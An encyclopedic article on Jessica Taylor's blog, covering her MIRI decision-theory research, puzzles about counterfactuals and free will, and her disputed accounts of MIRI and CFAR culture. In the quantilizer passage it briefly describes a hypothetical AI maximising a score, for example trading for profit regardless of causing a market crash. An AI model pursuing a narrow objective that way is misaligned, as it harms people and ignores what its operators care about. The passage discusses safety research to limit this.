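# Unstable Ontology: Jessica Taylor's blog on decision theory, AI and rationalist institutions

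## The author, the institutions and the decision problems behind the blog

Unstable Ontology is the blog of Jessica Taylor, a computer scientist who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) from 2015 to 2017. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, then studied the mathematical theory of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. In philosophy, an ontology is an account of what sorts of things exist. On the blog, Taylor writes about how agents should choose, whether they could have chosen otherwise, how soon AI will match human abilities, whether machines can be conscious, and how the institutions around MIRI worked.

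She also posts on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and AI, under the name jessicata. Her posts there usually link to the original, with a comment thread underneath. Of the twenty posts that Taylor put on LessWrong between the end of December 2023 and February 2025, eleven link to the blog's own site, six link to a Substack newsletter with almost the same name, and three have no outside link. Some of her technical work also appears on the Alignment Forum, a companion site for alignment research that shares its posts with LessWrong. The essays were circulating by July 2019, when Milan Griffes's link post *"The AI Timelines Scam"* (2019), on another forum, linked to one of them and separately to the LessWrong copy for comments. Taylor was still posting in January 2026.

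Twenty posts on the blog vary widely in subject. They include a proof that one problem about guessing is easier than the halting problem, a note on betting in prediction markets, yearly reviews of other people's AI predictions, and a 43-minute read on the spiritual themes in conversations with the language model Claude. Much of the rest deals with decision theory, an interest Taylor brought from MIRI and LessWrong.

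### MIRI, CFAR and LessWrong

MIRI began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name after 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. LessWrong developed among the same people between 2006 and 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, wrote most of the site's early material, a long series of essays on probability, human error and AI called the Sequences. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), also in the Bay Area, ran workshops on reasoning and self-improvement that drew on similar ideas.

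MIRI and CFAR shared people and programmes. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced that Andrew Critch, a mathematician and cofounder of CFAR, had joined as its fifth research fellow. That summer the two organisations also ran a fellows programme for people who wanted to do alignment research. In *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2015), described its work as removing technical obstacles to beneficial smarter-than-human AI. MIRI was small and funded largely by donations. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) put its budget at $1.75 million for 2016 and between $2.1 and $2.5 million for 2017.

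In the same update, from April 2017, MIRI reported that its senior staff now thought artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might arrive sooner than they had supposed. The researchers did not agree on a date, and their pooled estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built such a system by 2035. But MIRI decided to start exploratory research that it would keep private until at least late 2017, partly to lower the risk that its results would speed up AI development.

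### Taylor's research at MIRI

Taylor took a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science at Stanford. Google then offered her a job in machine learning research and MIRI offered her one in alignment, according to her *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). She accepted lower pay at MIRI because she thought the problem more important and wanted colleagues who took the Sequences seriously. She had reached several of the Sequences' ideas on her own. Soares announced in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares* (2015) that she would start full-time in August 2015. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported her departure. In a later comment, Taylor said she left partly because she disliked MIRI's security policies and expected human-level AI later than the institute did. She has published independently since leaving.

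Reflective oracles are one of three lines of work from the MIRI years that matter for the blog, and they deal with a circularity. If two agents each try to predict the other by running a full simulation, neither simulation ever finishes, since each contains the other. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical black box that reports whether a program's chance of returning 1 is above or below some threshold, even when the program consults the box. A program could ask the box about itself and then do the opposite of what the box predicts. The box avoids contradiction by answering at random when the chance exactly equals the threshold. Agents with access to such a box can reason about one another as equals.

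Logical induction concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Someone who has not calculated the trillionth decimal digit of pi might reasonably give a one in ten chance that it is 7, although the answer is already fixed. Taylor and her coauthors described a procedure that assigns probabilities to unproved statements and improves them over time. They treated the probabilities as market prices and required that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

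Taylor's paper on quantilizers addresses a more practical worry, that an AI maximising a score may find a solution its operators would hate if the score leaves out something they care about. The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of choosing the single best action. With q at 1 per cent, no action becomes more than a hundred times as likely as in the original distribution, so the expected harm can grow by a factor of a hundred at most. This helps only if the ordinary actions are fairly safe.

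In 2016 Taylor led a new MIRI research programme on systems built with machine learning. By spring 2017 she was working with Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant on an odd failure of idealised prediction, in which a method that searches every computable hypothesis may give weight to hypotheses that contain agents with their own aims. Meanwhile, decision theory was moving away from formal proof and, as MIRI described it, towards probability and fixed points. A fixed point here is a solution in which a belief about what an agent will do matches what the agent does when it holds that belief. MIRI rated its progress in decision theory three out of five for both 2015 and 2016, compared with five out of five for the area that includes logical induction.

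### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

Taylor says the ideas she held before reading the Sequences included an answer to Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised this puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous in 1969. A very reliable predictor sets out two boxes, one transparent and one opaque, and a player then takes either the opaque box or both. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both.

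Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by what they are evidence for. It scores an act a by adding up, over every outcome o, the value of o times P(o | a), the probability of o given that the agent does a. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box scores 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both scores 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus $1,000, or $11,000, so an agent that follows EDT takes one box.

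Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by what they cause. In place of P(o | a), it uses the probability that o would occur if someone intervened to set the act to a and left everything earlier unchanged. The contents of the opaque box were settled earlier, so the choice doesn't affect them. For any probability p that the player assigns to the box being full, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. So an agent that follows CDT takes both, and usually leaves with $1,000. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor rewards people disposed to take one box, and that by the time of the choice it is too late to become such a person.

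The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a copy of the agent. Suppose two identical programs, in identical rooms, each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect; if they differ, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting earns a dollar more whatever the other program does, so a CDT agent defects. Its twin does the same, and each gets $1. An EDT agent cooperates, because its own cooperation is conclusive evidence that its twin cooperates too.

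Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) reaches the cooperative answer by a different route. It treats a choice as the output of a computation that may run in several places. The twins run the same computation, so they make the same choice. If Newcomb's predictor works by modelling the player, it also runs something like the player's computation, and under TDT the player takes one box. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed on LessWrong, gives the same answers here. Under UDT, the agent picks a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every possible series of observations, and chooses the one that looks best before any observation comes in.

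EDT and TDT give the same answers to these two problems. They differ in cases like the smoking lesion, an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a hidden lesion causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. On the usual reading, an EDT agent gives up smoking, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A TDT agent smokes, because the lesion is not a copy of its reasoning.

### Counterfactual mugging

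TDT and UDT differ on counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posed on LessWrong. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. The agent knows the rules and sees the coin land heads.

Before the toss, the arithmetic favours paying. A policy of paying on heads is worth

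½ × (−$10) + ½ × $1,000,000 = $499,995,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After heads the sum looks quite different: paying loses $10, refusing loses nothing, and the million dollars belonged to a toss that went the other way. An agent that follows CDT or EDT refuses. So does one that follows TDT, because it takes what it has seen into account before it asks what its computation should return. Under UDT the agent hands over the $10, since it carries out the policy that was best before the toss and does not reopen the question.

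An agent is dynamically inconsistent when the plan it ranks highest beforehand includes an act it will reject when the time comes, even though its goals haven't changed and it foresaw the situation. Taylor points out in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020) that TDT has this defect in counterfactual mugging. Before the toss, and before the predictor has examined it, such an agent that cares only about expected money would give up to $499,995 for a device that forced its later self to pay $10.

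It is less obvious that this makes refusal a mistake. Someone who has seen heads knows which world they are in, and the payment benefits no one in it. The case for paying assumes that an agent should want to be the sort that does well on average across the situations it might meet, and should keep acting that way when its own luck is bad. People who reject that assumption will consider the $499,995 irrelevant once the coin has landed.

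### 5 and 10, and programs that know their own code

In the last problem, 5 and 10, a $5 note and a $10 note lie on a table, and the agent may take one. Any sensible theory should have it take the $10 note, but problems arise when the agent has beliefs about itself.

Suppose an agent following EDT is certain it will take the five. To evaluate the ten, it needs the probability of each outcome given that it takes the ten. Calculating this requires dividing by the probability that it takes the ten, which is zero. The result is undefined, and a careless calculation could return any number, including one below five. In that case the agent takes the five, and its certainty proves correct. Taylor observes in *EDT Solves 5 and 10 with Conditional Oracles* that this trap is extremely unstable, because once the agent gives even a tiny probability to taking the ten, its estimates are exactly right.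 She used this to build a version of EDT that escapes the trap in this problem.

A CDT agent avoids the division by zero because it imagines an intervention that sets its act to "ten" and works out the result. It then takes the ten. TDT and UDT agents do the same if they have a sound way to suppose that their computation returned "ten", but that supposition is hard to define for a program that can read its own code.

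One attempt has the program look for proofs of statements such as "if I take the five, I get $5" and "if I take the ten, I get $10", and act on the best result. In ordinary logic, though, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Let S be the claim that if the program takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets nothing. If the program found a proof of S, it would take the five. S would then be true, because the program would get $5 and the statement about the ten would have a false first half. This reasoning can be carried out in the program's own logic, so the program can prove that S is true if S is provable. By Löb's theorem, a result from the 1950s, a system that can prove this about a statement can prove the statement itself. A proof of S therefore exists, and if the program finds it before a better one, it takes the five without making a logical error.

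Older theories could ignore the difficulty because they placed the agent outside its environment, where it could try any input. Summarizing this research in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017), Garrabrant writes that an agent inside the world it reasons about needs an explicit account of counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Taylor looks for a way to do without logical counterfactuals in their usual form. She illustrates the problem with a robot that learns that its source code is a certain program, A. The robot believes that it can do either X or Y, and it does X. Later it runs A on the observations it had at the time, and A returns X, as it must. The robot still wants to say that it could have done Y. But in a world where it saw the same code and did Y, A would have to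 return Y on those same observations, and A's output is as fixed as the product of seven and eight. A supposition of this kind is a logical counterfactual. The robot can reason about it for a few steps, but it already knows that A returns X, which contradicts the supposition.

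## Choice and counterfactuals in the posts of 2020

The robot that learns its own source code comes from the third of four posts on how an agent can have a choice when a fixed program produces everything it does. Taylor began with the agent's own point of view and turned it into a rule for decisions. She then preferred an account in which an agent that acted otherwise would have had different code. After modelling the 5 and 10 problem in linear logic, she moved back towards her earlier view.

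### Critical agential ontology

Most decision theories start with physics, which determines what would follow from each act, and then define an agent as anything that chooses acts for their consequences. Taylor's post on critical agential ontology, the earliest of the four, reverses this order. It starts with an agent that observes, thinks and acts, then defines consequences in terms of what such an agent could test, and physical law in terms of consequences. The word "critical" reflects the influence of Karl Popper, who regarded scientific claims as conjectures that somebody could in principle refute.

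An agent that believes "I will take action A" can refute this by taking action B. If it believes "I will take whatever action f returns" and can compute f, it can refute that too, by computing f and doing something else. But the agent can test the claim "if I take action A, I will then observe O" by taking A. The claim has a definite meaning even if the agent never takes A, and this is all Taylor needs to talk about the consequences of actions.

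She treats causation between outside objects the same way. Only someone able to strike a match can refute the claim that striking it will light it, so what causes what depends on what some agent is able to do. Similarly, an agent that chooses the height from which an object falls and reads a camera's record of the fall can refute the claim that gravity is constant for every height in that setup, but not the same claim about the whole universe.

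The difficult case is a law about the agent itself. Suppose a computer C takes input from a camera, drives a motor and keeps a full record of its past states. The agent may wonder whether it "effectively runs on" C. The hypothesis is false if, under some policy the agent could adopt, its observation or action would differ from C's at some time. Otherwise, the two match whatever the agent chooses. An agent can effectively run on several computers at once, so the account allows for identical copies.

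The agent cannot simulate C and do the opposite, as it did with f, because C may never halt. The agent has to pick a time t and simulate C up to that step, and by the time the simulation gets there, t has passed and the agent has already acted. A much faster computer outside could run a copy of C and show the agent the result in advance. The agent's action would then depend on the message, and the outside computer would have to show its copy the same message before knowing what it should be. For an agent that always does the opposite of the message, no message is correct. Taylor concluded that if free will and determinism are compatible, it is because of this limit on what an agent can know. She found no contradiction in the account, but did not prove that there is none.

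She contrasted her view with that of Gary Drescher, an AI researcher who describes agents from the outside. For Drescher, a machine makes choices if its acts connect with its goals in the right way, so that one can ask whether a different act would have served those goals better. A machine can make choices in this sense even in a universe whose whole history is fixed. Taylor denied that anyone has a viewpoint from which the whole history is fixed. Every observer is at some place and time in the universe, and from there the observer's next act is still open. She did not expect the two views to predict different experimental results.

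Readers on LessWrong objected that a decision can seem open to the person making it and still be fixed. Taylor compared the two viewpoints to frames of reference in relativity, in which observers can correctly give different speeds for the same object. One commenter replied that relativity leaves some things the same for every observer, and that Taylor had given no reason to think determinism varied. As an example, Taylor said that before she wrote a post, nothing had determined whether she would write it, and that afterwards something had. She later reworded this to say that the post had not happened at the earlier time and had happened by the later one. A determinist can accept the reworded version, so the example does not settle the dispute.

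### Subjective implication decision theory

In her next post, Taylor turned this into a rule for choosing. The agent works out what each act implies, given its beliefs, and takes the act that implies the highest reward.

In her version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent gets 10 if its twin cooperates, plus 1 if the agent itself defects. The agent believes that it runs on C, and that the twin's computer, C′, started in the same state and follows the same rules. Both receive the same observations until the rewards arrive. It can therefore infer:

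- If I cooperate, C cooperates, so C′ cooperates, and I get 10.
- If I defect, C defects, so C′ defects, and I get 1.

The agent cooperates. A CDT agent defects, because it imagines changing the output of C alone.

In Newcomb's problem, the agent believes that the predictor filled the opaque box if and only if the agent will take only that box. Taking one box then implies $1,000,000 and taking both implies $1,000, so the agent takes one. Both implications rely on beliefs the agent holds with certainty. Taylor noted that the rule is ambiguous when an agent has only partial knowledge. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, neither implication follows.

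Taylor first had to adjust counterfactual mugging, because heads and tails never occur in the same world, so no agent could refute a claim about the predictor's accuracy across both. In her version, the predictor makes its forecast before the toss and hides it from the agent. After heads the agent refuses to pay, so the rule has the same dynamic inconsistency as TDT. She suspected that a different idea of personal identity, one that did not treat an agent as a single sequence of observations and actions, would fix this, but she had not worked it out.

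The post originally said that the rule diverged from EDT. When a commenter asked where, Taylor agreed that the two looked quite similar and changed the text. She was no longer clear how EDT and TDT differed, except that EDT has trouble when an agent is sure of its own act. She also confirmed that her rule pays in XOR blackmail. There, a blackmailer knows whether the agent's house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000 to fix, and can predict whether the agent will pay. The blackmailer sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if exactly one of these is true: the house has termites, or the agent will pay. Once the letter comes, paying implies that the house has no termites, so an EDT agent pays, and so does an agent following Taylor's rule. But paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, so an agent that never pays has them just as often and keeps its $1,000.

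Taylor realised after writing the post that an agent using her rule could also fall into the proof trap of the 5 and 10 problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls the misleading claim behind this trap, that the ten is worthless, a spurious counterfactual. Giving the agent some doubt about its hardware makes its counterfactuals well defined, but not necessarily reasonable. Taylor pointed to an existing remedy called playing chicken with the universe, in which the agent takes any act it proves it will not take. If its proofs are sound, it can never find such a proof.

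### Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals

In *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, Taylor argued that if a robot's code A returns X, no theory could make full sense of the robot's claim that it could have done Y with the same code. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Wolfgang Schwarz had made a similar complaint about that theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed. When mathematicians suppose something impossible, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and Schwarz knew of no good model for supposing it any other way.

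Counterfactual nonrealism holds that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had done Y. Before acting, the robot doesn't know which act it will take, so it can use ordinary "if" statements about each act to choose between them. Once it has run A and seen the answer X, every statement that begins "if I do Y" becomes trivially true. Subjective implication decision theory works this way. Taylor herself was a nonrealist until shortly before the post.

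Her main worry about nonrealism was that whether an agent has a choice depends on the observer. An observer with a faster computer may already know what the robot will do, and will then see no alternatives for it to choose between. This makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well. Nonrealism also does not remove the risk of spurious counterfactuals or the inconsistency in counterfactual mugging.

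Under policy-dependent source code, the robot could still have done Y, but other facts would have been different. A program can produce only one policy, so if the robot had done Y, it would have had a different program, B, and would have seen B when it looked at its code. This involves no contradiction, but it means that what an agent sees can depend on what it does later, whereas observations are usually assumed to depend only on earlier acts. Because the agent compares whole policies, the view fits naturally with UDT, and Taylor thought it would remove the inconsistency in counterfactual mugging. Schwarz had suggested something similar when he asked why an agent should not just suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given act, though he rejected the theory's answers for other reasons.

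The changes also extend into the past. If the robot has code B, its programmers wrote B, and something led them to do so. Taylor accepted this and expected the chain to end in different random events, starting conditions or laws of physics. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, finds a similar difficulty in standard theories of counterfactuals. If the laws are deterministic, these theories must deny either that the laws would still have held or that the universe would have begun the same way if a person had chosen differently. Gallow outlines a theory meant to preserve both claims.

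Abram Demski, who worked on the same problems at MIRI, doubted that an agent could learn much from worlds where its code was different. Suppose an agent has faced the 5 and 10 problem many times, and going left has always paid $10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having code that goes right despite this experience. The most likely world where it has such code may be very unlike the real one. The 5 and 10 problem might be extremely rare there, and going right might usually pay $100. The agent would then go right and collect $5.

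Taylor agreed that this was a problem, but thought logical counterfactuals had it too. If an agent that seemed to maximise its reward went right, one would naturally conclude that it was maximising something else or was not really a maximiser. Under a logical counterfactual, one has to believe that going right maximised its reward after all, which she considered the strangest of the three possibilities.

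Demski was not satisfied and imagined a series of possible agents, each with a built-in exception that makes it go right once it has gone left often enough. If rewards vary widely across their worlds, a few of these agents will be very lucky. The real agent may keep going right occasionally in the hope of being one of them, and so never settle on going left. Taylor conceded that such worlds could be weird in a problematic way and compared the case to the smoking lesion problem. Demski came to find her idea more plausible but still expected his example to defeat it.

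Taylor's reply reasonably answers which world an agent should imagine, but it doesn't explain why rewards in that world should guide a choice in this one. She agreed with another reader that nothing singles out a unique program B, though she thought this made no difference in most decision problems. She said the theory was not well worked out, but she preferred it because it avoided the contradiction that she thought would defeat any theory of logical counterfactuals.

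### The linear logic model

In linear logic, applying an assumption uses it up. Taylor's example is a vending machine with the rules "$1 → CandyBar" and "$1 → Gumball". Someone with one dollar can get either item but not both. A choice between two banknotes is irreversible in the same way, so in the last of the four posts she wrote the 5 and 10 problem as four rules:

```
TakeFive    : Start → End ⊗ $5 ⊗ ITookFive
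TakeTen     : Start → End ⊗ $10 ⊗ ITookTen
MachineFive : ITookFive → Ret(M, "Five")
MachineTen  : ITookTen → Ret(M, "Ten")
```

Start and End are the situations before and after the choice, and ⊗ means having things together. TakeFive turns Start into End together with a $5 note and a token showing that the agent took the five. M is the agent's program, and Ret(M, "Five") is the statement that M returns "Five". MachineFive lets the agent infer that statement from the token. The rules for ten work the same way. Unlike Start, the tokens are ordinary facts that the agent can use as often as it likes.

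The agent looks for a proof that leads from Start to End with as much money as possible, and the proof doubles as a plan of action. The best plan uses TakeTen. There is only one Start, and either act uses it up, so no proof can contain both. The logic therefore never contains facts about the outcomes of taking the five and taking the ten together. But someone can build either a proof with TakeFive or a proof with TakeTen, and both options remain open until the agent acts. On Taylor's reading, counterfactuals belong to the agent's map of the world, which allows for more than will actually happen.

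The agent cannot use MachineFive or MachineTen to learn in advance what M will return, because each needs a token that the agent gets only by acting. The agent could try running M instead. If M had to return a result within a fixed number of steps, the agent might finish running it before acting and then do the opposite of what it returned. Taylor acknowledged that the model would not work in that case.

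A spurious counterfactual arises if the agent becomes certain that M returns "Five". It can then plan to use TakeTen, collect ITookTen and apply MachineTen, which proves that M returns "Ten". This contradicts its certainty, and anything follows from a contradiction, including a terrible outcome or a prize of $1,000,000. An agent that notices the terrible outcome may avoid the ten and take the five, which makes its certainty correct. Taylor's agent instead looks for the highest reward it can guarantee. Because it can prove that taking the ten yields $1,000,000, it takes the ten, and M returns "Ten". The agent therefore could never have been correctly certain that M returns "Five".

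As Taylor wrote in the post, this solution is essentially the one in an earlier paper about UDT agents that search for proofs in a known order. A commenter asked what linear logic added. Others had hoped that it would block bad reasoning by letting the agent use its own choice only once, but her model did not do this. Such a limit could even cause trouble in Newcomb's problem, where the same fact about the agent's program has to explain both the predictor's forecast and the agent's choice of box.

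Taylor answered that the 5 and 10 problem was hard even without spurious counterfactuals. CDT and EDT had known failures on it, while TDT and UDT lacked a full formal statement and might depend on logical counterfactuals. She also compared her model with modal UDT, a version of UDT based on provability logic. Hers needed no infinite search for proofs, handled multi-step decisions more neatly, and worked for agents that did not know their own code. She thought it also gave better reasons for basing choices on "if" statements.

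A later post, *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, drew a related objection that spurious counterfactuals trouble only systems that use the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual "if", so avoiding them is weak evidence for any particular system. Taylor replied that she had discussed them in an appendix because readers close to MIRI would ask about them. Her main aim was a well-defined system in which an agent has choices and also believes that they match the output of a particular machine.

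CDT also allows for choices, she added, but only by imagining events that break the laws of physics. Suppose a demon would destroy the universe if anything broke those laws. Nothing ever breaks them, so the demon should make no difference. Yet a CDT agent would have to conclude that any act it was not going to take would destroy the universe.

The model combines choice and a fixed program in one formal system, but whether its agent has free will is a separate question. One suggestion in the same exchange is that the agent merely models its situation as though it had free will.

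Working through the linear logic model moved Taylor back towards counterfactual nonrealism, though she was still not confident in it. She became less worried about nonrealism's trouble with judging other agents' choices. She became more worried about policy-dependent source code, because it needs a collection of deterministic universes, while the linear logic model needs only one.

### Later posts

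Wei Dai later asked Taylor whether she still endorsed the linear logic post, and she said she did. She thought policy-dependent source code worked less well than she had believed when she wrote about it. She called critical agential ontology "somewhat underspecified or problematic in places" but said it had led to more specific work, such as the linear logic model.

Researchers have not settled how to handle counterfactuals. One participant in the discussion of *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* is unsure what metaphysics makes sense for logical counterfactuals. Another cites Martín Soto's point that nobody has a principled way to decide which parts of a computation to change when supposing it had a different output.

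Taylor's recent posts do little to develop the proposals of 2020. *Self-Blackmail and Alternatives*, from February 2025, discusses people who try to force their future selves to keep resolutions. Taylor is sceptical, partly because someone making a New Year's resolution knows less about the coming year than they will when they have to keep it. She suggests looking instead for investments that make sense only if one will follow through. Someone who expects to train twice a week might buy a home gym, after asking whether the purchase would lead to the training and whether the result would be better than doing nothing. This is practical advice about dynamic inconsistency and does not use the formal ideas of 2020. It also does not carry over easily to counterfactual mugging, where the agent foresees both results of the coin toss and has no such gap in its knowledge.

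Taylor returned to free will and decision theory in an August 2025 essay that takes the most minimal position available on a series of philosophical questions. On this view, if an agent is a particular physical system, then the same physics, inputs and random events allow it only one act, so it could not have done otherwise in any sense. She rejects both causal and logical counterfactuals. That leaves either evidential decision theory (EDT) or the view that there is in general no fact about which act by a given agent would best achieve a goal. An outside observer can still predict that people with certain habits will tend to succeed in business, but she does not assume that this prediction gives the agent a rule to follow.

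In 2020, Taylor treated the agent's freedom as basic and rejected the outside view. Her later essay keeps her doubts about counterfactuals but drops the assumption of a free agent. It also accepts that the future exists just as the past does, which brings it closer to Drescher's view. She offered her account as a simple base for others to build on and acknowledged that it might be false.

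## The 2021 accounts of MIRI and CFAR and the replies to them

In October and December 2021, Taylor published two long posts about MIRI, where she had worked on decision theory, and the people around CFAR. The posts mostly cover 2017, when, in her view, it became much harder to think aloud in both places. Many of those people replied in the comments and disagreed about what had happened, how bad it was and what had caused it.

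### The comparison with Leverage

Taylor wrote the first post in response to Zoe Curzi, a former member of Leverage Research. Leverage, another Bay Area group, studied psychology in the hope of making its members far more capable. Curzi's *My Experience with Leverage Research* came out on 13 October 2021, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. She described trainers who did intimate psychological work on people they also lived with or made funding decisions about. After she left, it took her years to trust herself again.

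Someone who had visited Leverage for a couple of months in 2014 supported much of this in a LessWrong thread, *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*. The visitor said members worked about 80 hours a week and hoped to turn themselves into people like Elon Musk. The visitor also rated several organisations, including MIRI and CFAR, on how far they could distort a person's sense of reality. Leverage scored about 9, and none of the others scored more than about 7.

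Aella, a friend of Curzi's, commented that established rationalist communities, the circles around LessWrong, had excellent norms that prevented this kind of harm. In her experience, things went wrong when a strong leader was combined with an isolated subgroup and new norms. Taylor thought this was definitely false. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she argued that most of what people considered bad about Leverage had also happened around MIRI and CFAR between 2017 and 2019.

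Taylor did not try to settle which was worse, and she cautioned against blame because many people, herself included, had contributed. She also did not think it helped much to call either group a cult, because ordinary companies could also do their employees serious psychological harm and the label made Leverage seem further from normal working life than it was.

### Secrecy and the duty to save the world

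Taylor traced part of the trouble to MIRI's shorter AI timelines and its turn to private research in 2017. She wrote that researchers there were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were to talk to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects.

Colleagues also discouraged Taylor from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, because they thought an open conversation among rationalists would bring it closer. She expected it later than they did, so the policy kept her from making her case. One person told her that if she doubted AI was coming soon, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging whose reasoning to trust. She later added a note that Yudkowsky would firmly reject that way of settling a question.

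Leverage had asked departing members to sign an informal agreement not to speak badly of it. In *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0*, a LessWrong discussion, one reader wanted to see the wording and would have minded the agreement less if it also ruled out praise. Nobody pressed Taylor to sign anything similar when she left MIRI. She complained about informal pressure, which is harder to document, and about a rule that made the pressure hard to discuss.

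All this mattered more because of the stakes. People around MIRI said its task was to complete a formal theory of how a safe AI should reason and choose before the rest of the world built a general AI, which they said would probably happen in less than 20 years. They thought they had a chance because they were "actually trying" and others weren't. Taylor gradually came to feel that solving alignment was her job in particular, because she had special skills and nobody else seemed able to do it.

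Taylor did not object to ambition, and she considers her own work rare and important. But she thought a group that believes itself uniquely able to save the world tends to stop learning from outsiders, and that its members feel pressure to attempt, or pretend to attempt, things beyond their abilities. As an example of MIRI's thinking, she recalled Soares describing a plan in which a narrow AI would help create an emulated human mind, and a small group including that mind could then take over the world. Soares replied that the group need not be MIRI and that this was one possible plan, not a fixed one. Taylor added his clarification to the post.

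### Debugging and responsibility

"Debugging" at CFAR meant helping someone find and fix a mental obstacle, much as a programmer fixes a fault in code. Taylor thought most of the techniques were good and had learned a lot from them, but she was troubled that a senior person could tell a junior one that they were being defensive and would not accept the same remark in return. She noted that therapy has this imbalance too, but the professional norm is for people to get therapy from strangers, whereas at CFAR the person doing the debugging might also be a boss or a friend.

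Taylor wrote that Anna Salamon, then head of CFAR, did a lot of the debugging. Salamon accepted part of this. When a colleague estimated that the debugging had gone wrong with about three members of staff, she said he was understating both the number of people and how bad it sometimes was. She also said debugging had probably taken up fewer hours at CFAR than at Leverage, and that most CFAR staff, especially in recent years, had suffered little or no harm from it.

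Taylor added two more of Salamon's replies to the post as corrections. The first concerned a CFAR instructor who had said yes when Taylor asked whether the idea was to improve yourself until you became Elon Musk. Salamon said that some people did have that plan, but that there was usually room for people who did not want to change themselves. The second concerned Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI years earlier and was working with Taylor in 2017. Taylor remembered Salamon objecting that Vassar's criticism of Yudkowsky would leave people unsure who their leader was, and so less motivated. Salamon said she had been worried about bias, because the criticism only ever pushed people's opinions down. Taylor printed this next to her own recollection, which she did not withdraw.

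Leverage had a clear boundary between members and everyone else, whereas CFAR invited different people to different events, and many of them, including Taylor, also found their friends and housemates in the same circle. This made it hard to say which organisation, if any, was responsible when someone got into difficulty, and a person in crisis might have no one with a duty to help. Taylor acknowledged that the lack of a clear boundary weakened her case, since some of the people she had in mind had never worked for MIRI or CFAR.

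Some people in the community did try to help. In a later comment in *Adele Lopez's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, a person who writes of "CFAR and I" recalls tracking mental health crises in the wider community, organising care and spending more than 200 hours on psychosis. They felt their main duty was to AI risk and to recruiting people to work on it, and they mostly stopped the mental health work around 2018. The help depended on someone who had taken it on informally and could give it up.

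Near the start of the post, Taylor described what she had liked about MIRI. She found the mathematics fun, at least for a time, and the conversations fascinating, and she did some of her best research there. She did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university, and had no reason to think either would have been better for her.

### The exchange with Scott Alexander

In October 2017, a few months after leaving MIRI, Taylor had a psychotic break that involved psychedelic use and led to a stay in a psychiatric hospital. She had come to believe that she could destroy the world through subtle movements of her mind. She asked whether this belief was surprising, given that she had spent more than a year among people who encouraged her to take seriously the idea that a blog post about AI forecasts could destroy the world. She also reported several other crises in the same social circle.

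Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that Taylor had left out the most important part of the story. He wrote that she had belonged to a group around Vassar that saw ordinary society, including MIRI and CFAR, as corrupt and traumatising. According to Alexander, the group urged people to break free of it through difficult conversations and psychedelic drugs, and the drugs and paranoia together sometimes led to psychosis. He thought that most of the crises Taylor listed involved this group or an offshoot of it, and that the main link to MIRI and CFAR was that the group recruited from the same network. He admitted that he did not have hard evidence for every point, and said he did not think Vassar caused harm on purpose.

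Vassar disputed this, and after they talked, Alexander added an update to his comment. They agreed that a cluster of related cases had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community, that Vassar had influenced some of the people in it, and that he might not have been a central member. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that other people then spread, which Vassar also denied.

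Taylor replied that rationalists had mocked Leverage for worrying that its members could plant harmful "mental objects" in one another, yet Alexander was now saying that Vassar could help bring on psychosis by talking to people, in some cases through an intermediary. If such subtle influence is weak, she argued, Leverage's fears were silly, but the charge against Vassar fails too. If it is strong, the charge is plausible, but Leverage was trying to understand something real and important, even if its theories were wrong.

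Alexander agreed that the position was awkward. He thought people should generally trust one another's judgement, but that anyone who believes cults are possible has to allow some exceptions. He accepted that he was being somewhat inconsistent, and preferred that to making his views consistent too early and missing something.

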